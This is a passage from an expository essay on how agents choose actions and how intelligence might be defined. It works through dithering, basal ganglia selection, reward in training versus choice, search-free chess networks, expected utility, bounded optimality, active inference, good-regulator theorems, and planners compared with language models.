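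The ethologist Konrad Lorenz's scheme, which he had illustrated with water filling a tank, failed for a different reason. The pressure to drink could be high when the animal was hardly thirsty and low when it badly needed water, because the pressure depended on how thirsty the animal had been over time.

The winning scheme could find compromises. Suppose good food to the south adds 0.8 to the score for going south, poorer food to the west adds 0.6 to the score for going west, and a hazard near the southern food subtracts 0.5 from the score for going south. The totals are 0.3 for south and 0.6 for west, so the animal goes west. If it decided by hunger alone, it would go south. But adding up scores was not enough. In the first version of this scheme, the animal did not prefer eating food to approaching it, and its fitness was always zero.

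Tyrrell designed the extensions to the winning scheme himself and tuned all the mechanisms by hand, so small differences in the table mean little, as he acknowledges. His preference for a scheme in which every need influences the choice until the end is also open to dispute. Bryson reports in *hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection* that a reactive hierarchy did better than fully parallel systems in the same simulated environment.

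None of the five mechanisms learns, although the animal remembers where it has found food and water. The best mechanism still achieved 33 times the fitness of the worst. A definition of intelligence that mentioned only learning would not account for this difference.

### Dithering

An animal that always attends to its strongest need can waste most of its time walking back and forth, which researchers call dithering. Suppose its hunger is 0.52 and its thirst 0.50, each mouthful of food or water lowers the matching need by 0.04, and the food is a long way from the water. For simplicity, neither need grows while the animal walks. It takes one bite, which lowers its hunger to 0.48. Thirst is now stronger, so it walks to the water and takes one sip, after which hunger is stronger again.

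The cure is to add a bonus, here 0.15, to whichever need the animal is already attending to.

| Mouthful | No bonus | Hunger and thirst afterwards | With bonus | Hunger and thirst afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | eats | 0.48, 0.50 | eats | 0.48, 0.50 |
| 2 | drinks | 0.48, 0.46 | eats | 0.44, 0.50 |
| 3 | eats | 0.44, 0.46 | eats | 0.40, 0.50 |
| 4 | drinks | 0.44, 0.42 | eats | 0.36, 0.50 |
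| 5 | eats | 0.40, 0.42 | eats | 0.32, 0.50 |
| 6 | drinks | 0.40, 0.38 | drinks | 0.32, 0.46 |

After the fifth bite, hunger with its bonus is 0.47, less than 0.50, so the animal goes to drink. It takes nine sips before returning to the food. Over the first 14 mouthfuls it walks between the two places once, whereas the animal without a bonus does so 13 times.

The bonus has to be large enough to justify the walk but small enough to allow interruptions. If a predator appears and the need to escape is 0.99, an animal with a bonus of 0.15 stops eating at once, as it should, but one with a bonus of 0.6 would go on eating. Household thermostats similarly switch the heating on at 19.5 degrees and off at 20.5, because a single switching point would turn the boiler on and off constantly.

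Tyrrell cured dithering in his drives mechanism differently, by letting nearby food or water strengthen the need for it. Roughly, he used

strength of need = 0.95 × deficit × (1 + stimulus),

where the stimulus is large when the food or water is close. If the stimulus is 1 for the food in front of the animal and 0.2 for the distant water, the animal in the example takes six bites before it leaves. It doesn't have to remember what it was doing, as it must with a bonus. If food and water are equally close, the stimulus no longer keeps it at one of them, but switching then costs very little.

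### A selector in the vertebrate brain

In 1999 Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney proposed that the basal ganglia, a group of connected structures deep in the vertebrate brain, are specialised for resolving such conflicts. Part of their argument was that a central selector needs fewer connections. If 20 competing systems all inhibit each other directly, they need 20 × 19 = 380 connections. If each has one connection to a central selector and one back, 40 are enough, and adding another system takes only two more.

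On this account, the output neurons of the basal ganglia are normally active and hold back the brain's motor systems. Each competing system sends the basal ganglia a signal that is stronger the more urgent its action is. The strongest signal silences the output neurons that hold back its own action, while another pathway keeps the other actions held back. The mechanism can therefore choose an action by comparing urgencies, without predicting results. The account doesn't explain where the urgencies come from, and other parts of the brain could base them on predictions.

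The proposal's supporters have tested it by using a model of these circuits to control a robot. In the preprint *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, Prescott, Montes Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) varied the simulated level of dopamine, a chemical that these circuits depend on. When there was too little dopamine, the robot slowed down and eventually couldn't start moving, much like people with severe Parkinson's disease. Too much caused parts of losing actions to interfere with the winning one. The review *natural action selection modeling* notes that models have also linked Huntington's disease, schizophrenia and obsessive-compulsive disorder to these circuits. Such results show that the circuit could select actions and would fail in ways that resemble known disorders, but they don't show that real brains use it to select actions.

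Experiments on animals are more direct, and their results are mixed. In 2010 Alexxai Kravitz and colleagues used light to activate particular cells in the basal ganglia of mice. Activating one pathway made the mice move more and activating another made them freeze, which fits the idea of releasing and applying brakes. But in 2013 Guohong Cui and colleagues found that both pathways become active when a mouse starts to move. This rules out a simple division into "go" and "stop", but one pathway could still release the chosen action while the other suppresses the rest. Michel Desmurget and a colleague found a result that is harder for the proposal to explain. When they temporarily blocked part of the output of the basal ganglia in monkeys, the monkeys moved more slowly but could still make the correct movements. The basal ganglia may therefore have more to do with how vigorously an animal acts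 than the proposal suggests, at least for well-practised movements.

### Reward in training and reward at the moment of choice

Designers built the thermostat, Brooks's robot and Tyrrell's animals by hand. Reinforcement learning can produce a policy that also acts on the present situation alone. The equations show why it can be misleading to say that such a system chooses whatever brings the most reward.

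Take the cleaning robot in the hall again, but this time give it a single adjustable number, z, instead of two estimates. It turns right with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

After each right turn, a standard training method changes z by

learning rate × reward × (1 − p).

When z is 0, the robot turns right half the time. If the learning rate is 0.1 and each right turn brings a reward of 10, the probability rises to 0.62 after one right turn, 0.71 after two and 0.76 after three. The reward appears only in the second formula, so if the engineer now ends the training and removes the reward signal, the robot will still turn right 76% of the time.

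The AI safety researcher Alex Turner made this argument in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. He compared reward to a chisel. It shapes the network during training, but the finished network need not represent reward, let alone pursue it. Under Tinbergen's four questions, reward belongs to development and explains little about causation. It explains how the robot came to turn right, but finding out how the robot makes each choice requires looking at z.

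Other researchers have replied that this doesn't hold for every kind of reinforcement learning. The original cleaning robot compares two of its own estimates of reward each time it acts, so it does consult something like reward, though not the signal itself. Some planning systems also predict the reward that each sequence of actions would bring. Reward can also still matter after training ends. For example, an agent that stays with a lever after a win and switches after a loss uses the latest reward as an observation, even though its rule never changes.

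Another reply is that training could produce a system that aims at reward, since such a system would usually score well in training. Turner accepts that this is possible but denies that it happens automatically. The disagreement is about what training tends to produce, which we can't determine from a formula. We would need to examine trained networks, or change what brings reward and see how the networks behave.

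### Chess without search

In 2024 a team at Google DeepMind measured how well a trained neural network could play chess, a game people associate with thinking ahead, without searching through possible continuations during the game. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) explains that the strongest chess programs at the time combined a neural network with this kind of search.

"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" describes a network with 270 million weights, trained to reproduce evaluations of positions from ten million games. The evaluations came from Stockfish, a leading chess program that does search. During a game, the network receives the current position and estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level.

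The network learned from Stockfish's outputs rather than from reward. Stockfish had searched to produce them, so the network's choices still depend heavily on that earlier search. The network's estimate of the chance of winning is also a kind of prediction. But during a game, the program never generates the positions a move could lead to, so it can't check whether its estimate is right.

Its weaknesses resemble those of simpler systems that act on the present moment. The network's input was only the current position, so it couldn't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time, which allows the opponent to claim a draw. It also had trouble finishing games it had almost won. When several moves all had an estimated chance of winning near 100%, the estimates gave little basis for choosing between them, and the network could switch from one winning plan to another without completing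 any, which is much like dithering. The team dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose the move in some of these positions.

Later that year, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) described networks designed to play as strongly as possible instead of imitating a program that searches. In one position, the largest network found the only move that saves the game and correctly judged the position a draw. The defender had a fortress, a set-up that the stronger side can't break through. In another position, the network pushed a pawn to trap a rook, a choice that depended on where one of the opponent's pawns stood. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the network finds such moves.

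The paper also mentions a 2024 study of an older version of these networks by Erik Jenner and colleagues. In positions with one clearly best line of play, the researchers could often read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity. The network may therefore have learned to work out some of what comes next, although nobody programmed it to search.

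## Choosing actions by predicting their results

If a chess network predicts some of what comes next, its predictions should affect which move it plays. Chen complains that most definitions of intelligence don't explain how. Under some, a system counts as intelligent for having an ability, such as learning fast, even if it never uses that ability. Others are based only on the final outcome. He asks how the general factor behind IQ scores would help someone survive on a desert island, or how an ability to adapt to the environment would determine the next move in a chess game.

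The ability to predict is not enough to define intelligence. Chen describes two people who predict rain equally well, but only one takes an umbrella. If intelligence were only accurate prediction, the two would be equally intelligent, and weather-forecasting software would be intelligent too.

### Putting a price on getting wet

To get from a forecast to an action, an agent also needs to know how good or bad each outcome would be. The standard theory gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and weights it by its probability:

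expected utility of an action = Σ (probability of each outcome, given the action) × (utility of that outcome).

Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7, carrying an umbrella costs 1 and getting wet costs 10.

| | Rain (0.7) | No rain (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Leave it at home | −10 | 0 | −7 |

Carrying an umbrella is the better choice at any chance of rain above 10%, so someone who put the chance at 30% would do the same as someone who correctly put it at 70%. Better predictions lead to better choices only when they change which action ranks highest.

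The person without an umbrella may not have made a mistake, though. If getting wet scores only −1 for him, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected score of −0.7, which is better than the −1 for taking it. An observer can't tell whether he is bad at choosing or just doesn't mind the rain.

The statistician Leonard Savage proved in the 1950s that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they were maximising expected utility, for some set of beliefs and values. Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that we can't infer from this what an agent has learned about the real world, since one may be able to assign beliefs and values even to an agent that acts at random. So expected utility is a standard for judging choices, which an agent can meet without calculating anything.

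### Looking several moves ahead

In a game, the result of a move depends on what the opponent does next. Suppose you can play A or B, your opponent has two replies to each, and the numbers show how good each resulting position is for you.

| Your move | After one reply | After the other | If the opponent replies well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Working backwards from the ends of the tree shows that B is the better move. The positions after A are better on average (5.5 against 4.5), but a good opponent will never let you have the 9. The same method works for longer trees, but the number of sequences grows very fast. With 20 possible moves at every turn, there are 400 sequences of two moves and 25.6 billion of eight, so a program has to be selective about which it examines.

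AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, did this with a neural network. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described it in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). Given a position, the network produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. The search then went down the tree again and again, each time following the move with the highest value of

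Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average estimate for the positions the search has reached through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, and n is the number of times the search has tried it. N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant, here 1. Suppose the search has tried move A eight times and move B once. A has a Q of 0.50 and a P of 0.6, so it scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.70. B has a Q of 0.45 and a P of 0.3, but it scores 0.45 + 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.90, so the search tries B next. If B keeps turning out badly, its score falls and the search goes back to A. In matches, the program played the move it had tried most often.

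With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185. When the team switched off the search and played the network's most probable move, its rating fell to 3,055. On this scale, a player rated 200 points higher wins about three games in four, so the network alone should win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program. The network alone was still nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

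These figures understate search's contribution, because the network had learned by imitating the moves that search selected in self-play games, much as the chess network had learned from Stockfish.

Go is also unusually well suited to looking ahead, because its rules give the program a perfect world model. Most agents have only an imperfect one. If a robot predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets ten steps in a row right about 60% of the time and twenty about 36%. At some point it does better to act, see what happened and plan again than to keep predicting.

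### When thinking takes time

In a timed game, a player who searches too long for a move loses. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian therefore argued in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that we should judge the program an agent runs rather than its individual decisions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better on average in the same environments. The time a program takes to compute counts against it because the world keeps changing while it runs.

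Suppose the cleaning robot can choose its route by a quick rule, a short search or a complete search. The routes are worth 70, 90 and 100 on average, before any deduction for the delay.

| Procedure | Time | Net value if a second costs 0.1 | If it costs 0.5 | If it costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick rule | 1 second | 69.9 | 69.5 | 67 |
| Short search | 10 seconds | 89 | 85 | 60 |
| Complete search | 100 seconds | 90 | 50 | −200 |

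Each procedure is best at one of the three prices. With a processor ten times as fast, the short search would be best even at the highest price, with 87 against 69.7 and 70 for the other two. So the best procedure depends on the machine as well as the problem.

If the robot first works out how long to think, that takes time too, and so does deciding how long to spend on it. Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress because their standard doesn't require the robot to find the best program itself. A designer, evolution or training may have produced it. The standard also excludes Block's table, which wouldn't fit on any machine that could exist.

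Bounded optimality neither requires intelligent choice to involve prediction nor rules it out. Where delays do a lot of harm, the best program may be one that simply reacts. Learning isn't required either, although in unfamiliar environments the best program will often be one that learns. The main difficulty is that finding the best program for a realistic machine is usually hopeless. Russell and Subramanian therefore also proposed a weaker standard, which a program meets if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do as well as the best program does on the original machine.

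### Preferred observations instead of reward

Active inference is a theory of choice that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. According to *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024), the principle describes all of an agent's cognitive behaviour as minimising free energy, a measure of how well the agent's internal model fits its environment. Critics asked why such an agent wouldn't sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. A common reply is that the agent expects to see certain things, such as food, and acts to make those expectations come true.

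In practice, this means that the agent has preferred observations instead of a reward. It chooses the actions with the lowest expected free energy:

EFE(a) = − E[log P̃(o)] − E[KL(Q(s | o, a) ‖ Q(s | a))].

- a is the sequence of actions under consideration, o stands for the observations it may lead to, and s for the states of the world. E is an average over the observations the agent predicts.
- P̃(o) expresses the agent's preferences as probabilities, with the observations it likes best getting the highest ones.
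- E[log P̃(o)] is the pragmatic value. It is high if the agent expects to see what it prefers.
- Q(s | a) is what the agent expects the state of the world to be, and Q(s | o, a) is what it would believe after seeing o. KL measures how far apart the two are.
- The average of this distance is the epistemic value, or the amount the agent expects to learn.

Suppose the cleaning robot can go to one of two chargers, and prefers a green light (0.9) to a red one (0.1). The old charger gives a green light 70% of the time, at random. The new one either always works or never does, and the robot assigns a 60% probability to it working. The values below use base-2 logarithms.

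| Charger | Chance of green | Pragmatic value | Epistemic value | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.7 | −1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| New | 0.6 | −1.42 | 0.97 | 0.45 |

The robot tries the new charger because it will learn from one visit whether that charger works at all, even though the old one is more likely to work this time.

A common objection is that this is reward under another name, which is correct for the pragmatic value. Wei shows that one can convert any reward function into preferred observations by making P̃(o) proportional to e raised to the reward, and recover the reward by taking the logarithm. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (2021) treats the expression behind expected free energy as a negative reward and minimises it with ordinary reinforcement learning. Someone still has to decide what the agent prefers, which the paper describes as a challenge and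 tries to solve by learning preferences from experts.

The epistemic value isn't a reward in the usual sense, because it depends on how uncertain the agent is, not only on what happens in the world. But an agent that plans well for reward alone also has a reason to find things out. If the robot has ten trips left and gets a reward of 1 for each green light, always using the old charger gives an average total of 7. Trying the new one first, and going back to the old one if it doesn't work, gives an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 × 0.7 = 8.52.

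The two theories differ on the last trip, when nothing the robot learns can help it any more. A robot that maximises reward goes to the old charger, while one that minimises expected free energy still tries the new one. Wei proves a limit on how much reward an agent can lose this way compared with the best possible policy. The epistemic value makes up for planning that ignores the agent's ability to revise its beliefs along the way. But Wei warns that epistemic value can distract an agent from its task.

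*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) derives the planning rule from a general method of statistical inference, with separate terms for avoiding states whose observations are hard to predict and for learning how the world works. The derivation relies on special starting assumptions, constructed so that the sum equals expected free energy plus a penalty for complexity. It therefore shows how to compute such plans but gives little independent reason to think an agent should choose this way.

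### Does a good regulator need a model?

AlphaGo Zero and the robot with two chargers both use a world model. Whether every agent that chooses well has one depends partly on what counts as a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people now use the term for anything from learned simulators to video generators.

The best-known argument that a model is necessary is by Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, of that system, to give the title in full. They count regulation as successful if it makes the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how unpredictable they are, as low as possible. Their proof goes roughly like this:

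1. Suppose that on cold days a regulator sometimes turns on the heating, which leads to 20 degrees, and sometimes does nothing, which leads to 15.
2. If 20 degrees is the more common outcome overall, the regulator could lower the entropy by heating more often on cold days. If 15 is more common, it could do so by heating less often.
3. So a regulator with the lowest possible entropy never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes on the same kind of day.
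4. If it mixes responses that lead to the same outcome, it can drop all but one of them without any loss.
5. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has exactly one response to each state of the system.

Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model. They conclude that the brain must learn by modeling its environment if it is to be a successful and efficient regulator for survival.

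The theorem is correct, but it establishes much less than its title claims. Conant and Ashby say that some of the best regulators aren't models, though these are unnecessarily complex. Low entropy is also a strange measure of success, because a house that is always at 5 degrees would score perfectly. Richens and colleagues object that the mapping could assign the same response to every state, so a heater that is always on would count as a model of the weather. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* says this may be "the most misleading title and summary" its author has seen on a maths paper. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) argues more generally that theorems of this kind define "internal model" so loosely that even systems that don't use one meet the definition.

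Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that does cover every good regulator. They require only that, from some starting points, the agent and its environment stay within a set of good states forever. An observer can then interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs that change consistently with what it senses. For example, if a thermostat switches the heating on at 19.5 degrees and off at 20.5, an observer can interpret its "on" state as the belief that the room hasn't yet reached 20.5 degrees. That belief changes when the thermometer reads 20.5.

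But the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open and has only one state, which we could interpret as the belief that the wind isn't strong enough to move it. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and say that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent. We therefore can't use their theorem to determine whether an agent predicts anything when it chooses.

### What a general agent's choices reveal

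Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked instead what an agent must have if it can achieve many different goals. They were partly responding to Brooks, who had argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal one. Their agent receives a goal, such as "reach the kitchen, then the charger", and has a policy for every goal up to a certain depth, which is the number of steps that must succeed in order. Its chance of success only has to be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

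They prove that anyone who can see how such an agent acts for different goals can work out approximately what each action does in its environment. Suppose that when the robot turns right in the hall, it reaches the kitchen 80% of the time and otherwise slips. We don't know this figure, but we can give the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. Either way, it must turn right in the hall ten times, returning after each attempt. It meets the goal if it beeps first and then reaches the kitchen at most seven times, or if it flashes its light first and then reaches the kitchen more than seven times.

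More than seven successes has a probability of 68%, so a robot that is good at achieving goals flashes its light. If we change the number from seven to eight, "at most eight" has a probability of 62%, and the robot beeps. The change tells us that it typically succeeds about eight times in ten, so we estimate the probability as 0.8. For a true probability p, a depth n and a failure rate δ, the error is at most

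√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With p = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.19 at a depth of 11, 0.06 at 101 and 0.02 at 1,001. With δ = 0.9, it is about 0.06 at a depth of 1,001. Agents that can achieve longer goals therefore reveal more, even if they fail often.

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, that the agent sees everything relevant and doesn't act at random, and that every state can be reached from every other. This last assumption excludes irreversible accidents, such as a robot breaking when it falls down the stairs.

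Agents that care only about their next step are an important exception. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities, even roughly, from such an agent's choices, however good those choices are. The agent only needs to know which action is more likely to work, so it makes the same choice whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. This exception covers the thermostat and much of what Brooks's robot did.

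In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover the environment with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions, so the agent may act at random and needn't see everything. For agents that act at random, his proof requires δ to be below one half, and the beeping robot shows why. If it tossed a coin to decide between beeping and flashing, it would pick the better option half the time, and so do at least half as well as the best agent without knowing anything about the hall. He also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer kinds of goal than the full set.

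These results are much stronger than Conant and Ashby's, because an observer can use the recovered model to predict what will happen. But Richens and colleagues say that they prove only that the agent's policy contains the model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table that listed the right action for every goal and history would contain a world model in this sense, even though it would never predict anything.

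They also say that the agent "must have learned" its model, which goes beyond the theorem. The proof uses only the agent's behavior. If an engineer had programmed the whole policy by hand, we could recover the same probabilities from it, though the engineer would have had to learn them. The theorem therefore supports the view that general competence requires knowledge of the world, but doesn't settle whether the agent must have acquired that knowledge itself.

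### Chen's own definition

Chen defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction", and calls this the Extended Predictive Hypothesis. He calls the ability to benefit "gainability" and divides it into proposing actions and judging the value of the states they would lead to.

Expected utility takes the list of options as given, so proposing actions is a useful addition to it. Suppose a third person in the umbrella case realises that the shower will pass if she leaves half an hour later, which lowers her utility by only 0.5. She does better than the person with the umbrella, who never thought of waiting, although both predict the weather equally well. In a similar example from Chen, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until prices fall, while the other reserves olive presses cheaply and makes a fortune renting them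 out.

He also distinguishes two kinds of prediction. Spontaneous prediction is simulating actions and their consequences without an outside trigger, and it includes updating expectations when new information arrives. Reactive prediction is the fast pattern recognition that makes someone jump out of the way of a truck.

The definition does quite well on Carnap's test of similarity to ordinary usage. It explains why a weather forecast isn't intelligent, and why people praise the crow in the fable that drops pebbles into a pitcher to raise the water. It also allows for someone who doesn't mind the rain, because benefits depend on what a person values. But it needs a restriction like McCarthy's "computational part". A prisoner who foresees a rise in the price of olive oil isn't less intelligent than a merchant just because she can't profit from it.

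Chen's definition does worse on exactness. It gives no rule for combining accuracy with gainability, so we can't rank a cautious expert who predicts very well against an inventive amateur who predicts badly but has many good ideas. Chen thinks the amateur can still be highly intelligent. He argues that the definition is exact because it fits human prediction more closely than earlier ones did, but a closer fit shows similarity rather than exactness.

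Chen also uses "prediction" very broadly, describing problem solving as predicting the best action to take. If choosing an action counts as a prediction, then saying that intelligent agents choose by predicting explains nothing. The definition is informative only if "prediction" means predicting the results of actions, but then it leaves out systems that react well without predicting them. Chen reports an argument that an agent without predictions would effectively act at random, but a thermostat makes no predictions and its actions aren't random.

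On fruitfulness, Chen proposes testing people and machines in the same simulated world. A laundry robot, for example, would have to choose when to hang up the clothes and when to bring them in, and the tester would measure how wet the clothes were at the end. The test would measure the two parts separately, which is an advantage over a single score. But Carnap wanted a concept that supports many general laws, and Chen doesn't offer any yet. He concedes that his definition is less simple than one based on prediction alone.

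### Do present systems qualify?

Chen concluded in January 2026 that the AI agents then in wide commercial use aren't intelligent, because they lack spontaneous prediction or gainability. He doesn't report any tests of this kind, and in places he says only that we can't yet measure their intelligence. He supports his view partly by noting that other researchers find similar things missing, and that people often see these systems as unintelligent.

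Chen's own criteria support the opposite conclusion in at least some cases. One of his main examples of intelligence is a chess player who predicts what each move will lead to and chooses accordingly. AlphaGo Zero did this in Go by proposing moves, simulating what would follow, evaluating the resulting positions and revising its estimates as it searched. It began searching when its turn came, but people also often start thinking about a move when their opponent has played. AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, which is a good reason not to call it generally intelligent, but Chen himself says that better prediction in a single domain is an increase in intelligence.

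Richens and colleagues cite work suggesting that some agents learn to plan without being given a world model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes language models trained to predict how an agent's environment will change, and ways to combine these predictions with the agent's own decisions. The paper also says that research on language-model agents had focused almost entirely on choosing actions and that a general world model was still missing, so Chen was pointing to a real gap. But developers could work on this gap, and he would need measurements to show that a particular system still has it.

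The requirement to benefit is harder to assess. If an agent must improve its own condition, a program that books trains for other people may not meet the requirement, however well it books them. Yet Chen allows that someone who works hard for their family acts intelligently even if only the family benefits, as long as the person values the family's welfare. Whether a program values anything in that sense is a separate question from how well it predicts and chooses.

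### A theory that keeps learning

In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) also deny that current AI is intelligent, but for a different reason. They define agency as the capacity to act on predictions, which is close to what Chen means by intelligence, and they say current systems have agency. They think intelligence also requires learning, monitoring one's own learning, and changing what one can observe and do when predictions stop working.

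Their central measure is bi-predictability:

P = MI(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)).

S is the state the agent acts on, A is its action and S′ is the next state. H is entropy in bits, and MI is the number of bits by which knowing the state and the action reduces uncertainty about the next state. P can't exceed one half in any ordinary physical system. P was about 0.48 in simulations of a double pendulum, which takes no actions, and 0.33 for a trained program controlling a simulated running robot.

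P works well as an alarm. The team disturbed the running robot in 168 trials, for example by changing gravity or adding noise to its sensors. A monitor based on P and related quantities detected 89% of the disturbances, compared with 44% for one that tracked the reward, and it was about four times as fast. However, the monitor only ran alongside the agent, and the team hasn't yet tested the proposed step in which the agent uses the alarm to correct itself.

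P is much less useful for judging choices. Suppose the charger is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the robot can see which, and S′ records only whether it reaches the charger. A robot that always turns toward the charger always succeeds, so the outcome is certain and P is 0. A robot that turns at random succeeds half the time, and its state and action together determine whether it succeeds, so P is 1/(1 + 1 + 1), or 0.33. If S′ instead records which room the robot ends up in, both robots score 0.33. Hafez and colleagues could accept this, because they present P as a measure of how closely an agent and its environment are connected, not of success.

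Their conditions for agency are harder to defend. The state must not fully determine the action, the action must affect the next state beyond what the state already predicts, and prediction must be harder in one direction of time than in the other. In the first version of the example, the robot that turns at random meets all three conditions. The robot that always finds its charger fails the first two, because its action depends entirely on where it sees the charger. Likewise, a chess program that always plays its best move would have no agency unless its choices were made slightly random.

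The argument that current systems aren't intelligent also depends on a narrow criterion. Hafez and colleagues say that these systems don't monitor themselves because they don't calculate P. They compare their monitor to the thalamus, a deep brain structure that receives copies of sensory and motor signals, but they don't claim that the thalamus calculates P. By this criterion, nobody has shown that people are intelligent. Some AI agents can also write new programs for themselves, which arguably changes what they can observe and do.

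The running robot's policy was frozen during the tests, but Hafez and colleagues count the robot as meeting the theory's learning condition because it had learned in training. The condition therefore depends on how a system got its behaviour, not on whether it can still improve. If an engineer had written the same policy by hand, the robot would have behaved identically but failed the condition.

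## Systems that work without learning or without reinforcement

Few engineers could write a robot's running policy by hand, but in some fields people have written down what a machine should do, and the machine performs well without ever learning. Only a system that never learns could refute the claim that intelligence requires learning. Other systems do learn, but only by predicting or imitating, without any reward. They are relevant to a different claim, that intelligence comes from pursuing reward.

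### Deep Blue

In the 1980s, the designers of IBM's Deep Blue built two earlier chess machines at Carnegie Mellon University, ChipTest and Deep Thought, which examined between 500,000 and 700,000 positions a second. In 1988 Deep Thought became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament. Deep Blue had 480 special-purpose chips and examined about 200 million positions a second on average, according to its designers' slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design.

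It chose its moves by working backwards through a tree of moves and replies, with a shortcut called alpha-beta search. In the earlier game, the replies to move A leave you with 9 or 2, and the replies to move B leave you with 5 or 4. If the program looks at B first, it finds that B guarantees 4. If the first reply to A that it then examines leads to 2, it can drop A without examining the reply that leads to 9, because a good opponent will never let A be worth more than 2.

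With 35 legal moves at every turn, there are about 2.25 trillion sequences of eight moves, which Deep Blue would have needed about three hours to examine. If the program always examines the best move first, alpha-beta search gets the same answer from about three million sequences, in roughly 0.015 seconds. Real programs fall somewhere in between because they have to guess which move is best.

The search usually has to stop long before checkmate, so the program also needs a score for how good each position is. It might add 1 for an extra pawn and 0.3 for a well-placed rook, and subtract 0.6 for an exposed king, for a total of 0.7. According to the slides, the team wanted to include every such term from chess books, plus terms for every known weakness of computer players. If a new weakness appeared, they could deal with it in reprogrammable external hardware.

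So people did the learning. Generations of players found out that an exposed king is dangerous, and Deep Blue's designers found out where computers go wrong. The team also had a computer summarise about 700,000 grandmaster games to guide the opening moves, which is closer to learning from data, but this happened before the match. Deep Blue itself learned nothing from a loss, but the match rules let the team change the program between games, so the program and team together could learn a good deal overnight.

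### Planning from a description

Deep Blue's knowledge was useless outside chess. A general-purpose planner can work on any problem that someone describes to it in the right form, usually in a language called PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, give the example of a delivery company. The description of the action "drive" has two main parts:

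- **Conditions.** The truck is in the first city, and a road connects it to the second.
- **Effects.** The truck is in the second city and no longer in the first.

The user also lists the trucks, packages and cities, and specifies where everything is at the start and what the goal is. The planner then looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal.

Trying every sequence is impractical even for modest problems. With 5 trucks, 10 packages and 20 cities, each truck can be in 20 places and each package in 25 (a city or a truck), which makes about 3 × 10²⁰ possible situations. Planners therefore estimate how far each situation is from the goal and explore the ones that seem closest first. One common estimate comes from an easier version of the problem in which anything that becomes true stays true. In that version, a truck that drives from Paris to London counts as being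 in both cities.

Suppose the truck and a package are both in Paris, and the package has to get to London.

| First action | Estimated actions still needed | Actions really needed |
|---|---|---|
| Load the package | 2 (drive, unload) | 2 |
| Drive to London empty | 3 (drive back, load, unload) | 4 |

The planner tries loading first because that leaves the lower estimate. The estimate for driving off empty is too low because it omits the second trip to London, but the estimates still rank the two options correctly. The planner derives from the description alone that empty trips are wasteful, and the same program can plan for lifts or for a rover on another planet.

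### Planners against language models

For several years, studies found that language models couldn't reliably solve even simple planning problems. Corrêa and colleagues tested this again by giving three planners and seven language models 360 new problems, 45 from each of eight fields. Some involved stacking up to 477 blocks, with plans of more than 1,000 steps. PlanBench, the common earlier test, had at most 5 blocks and 16 steps. A separate program checked every plan the language models produced.

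The researchers then replaced every name, such as "drive", with a random string. This makes no difference to a planner but removes clues that a language model could use.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
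| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

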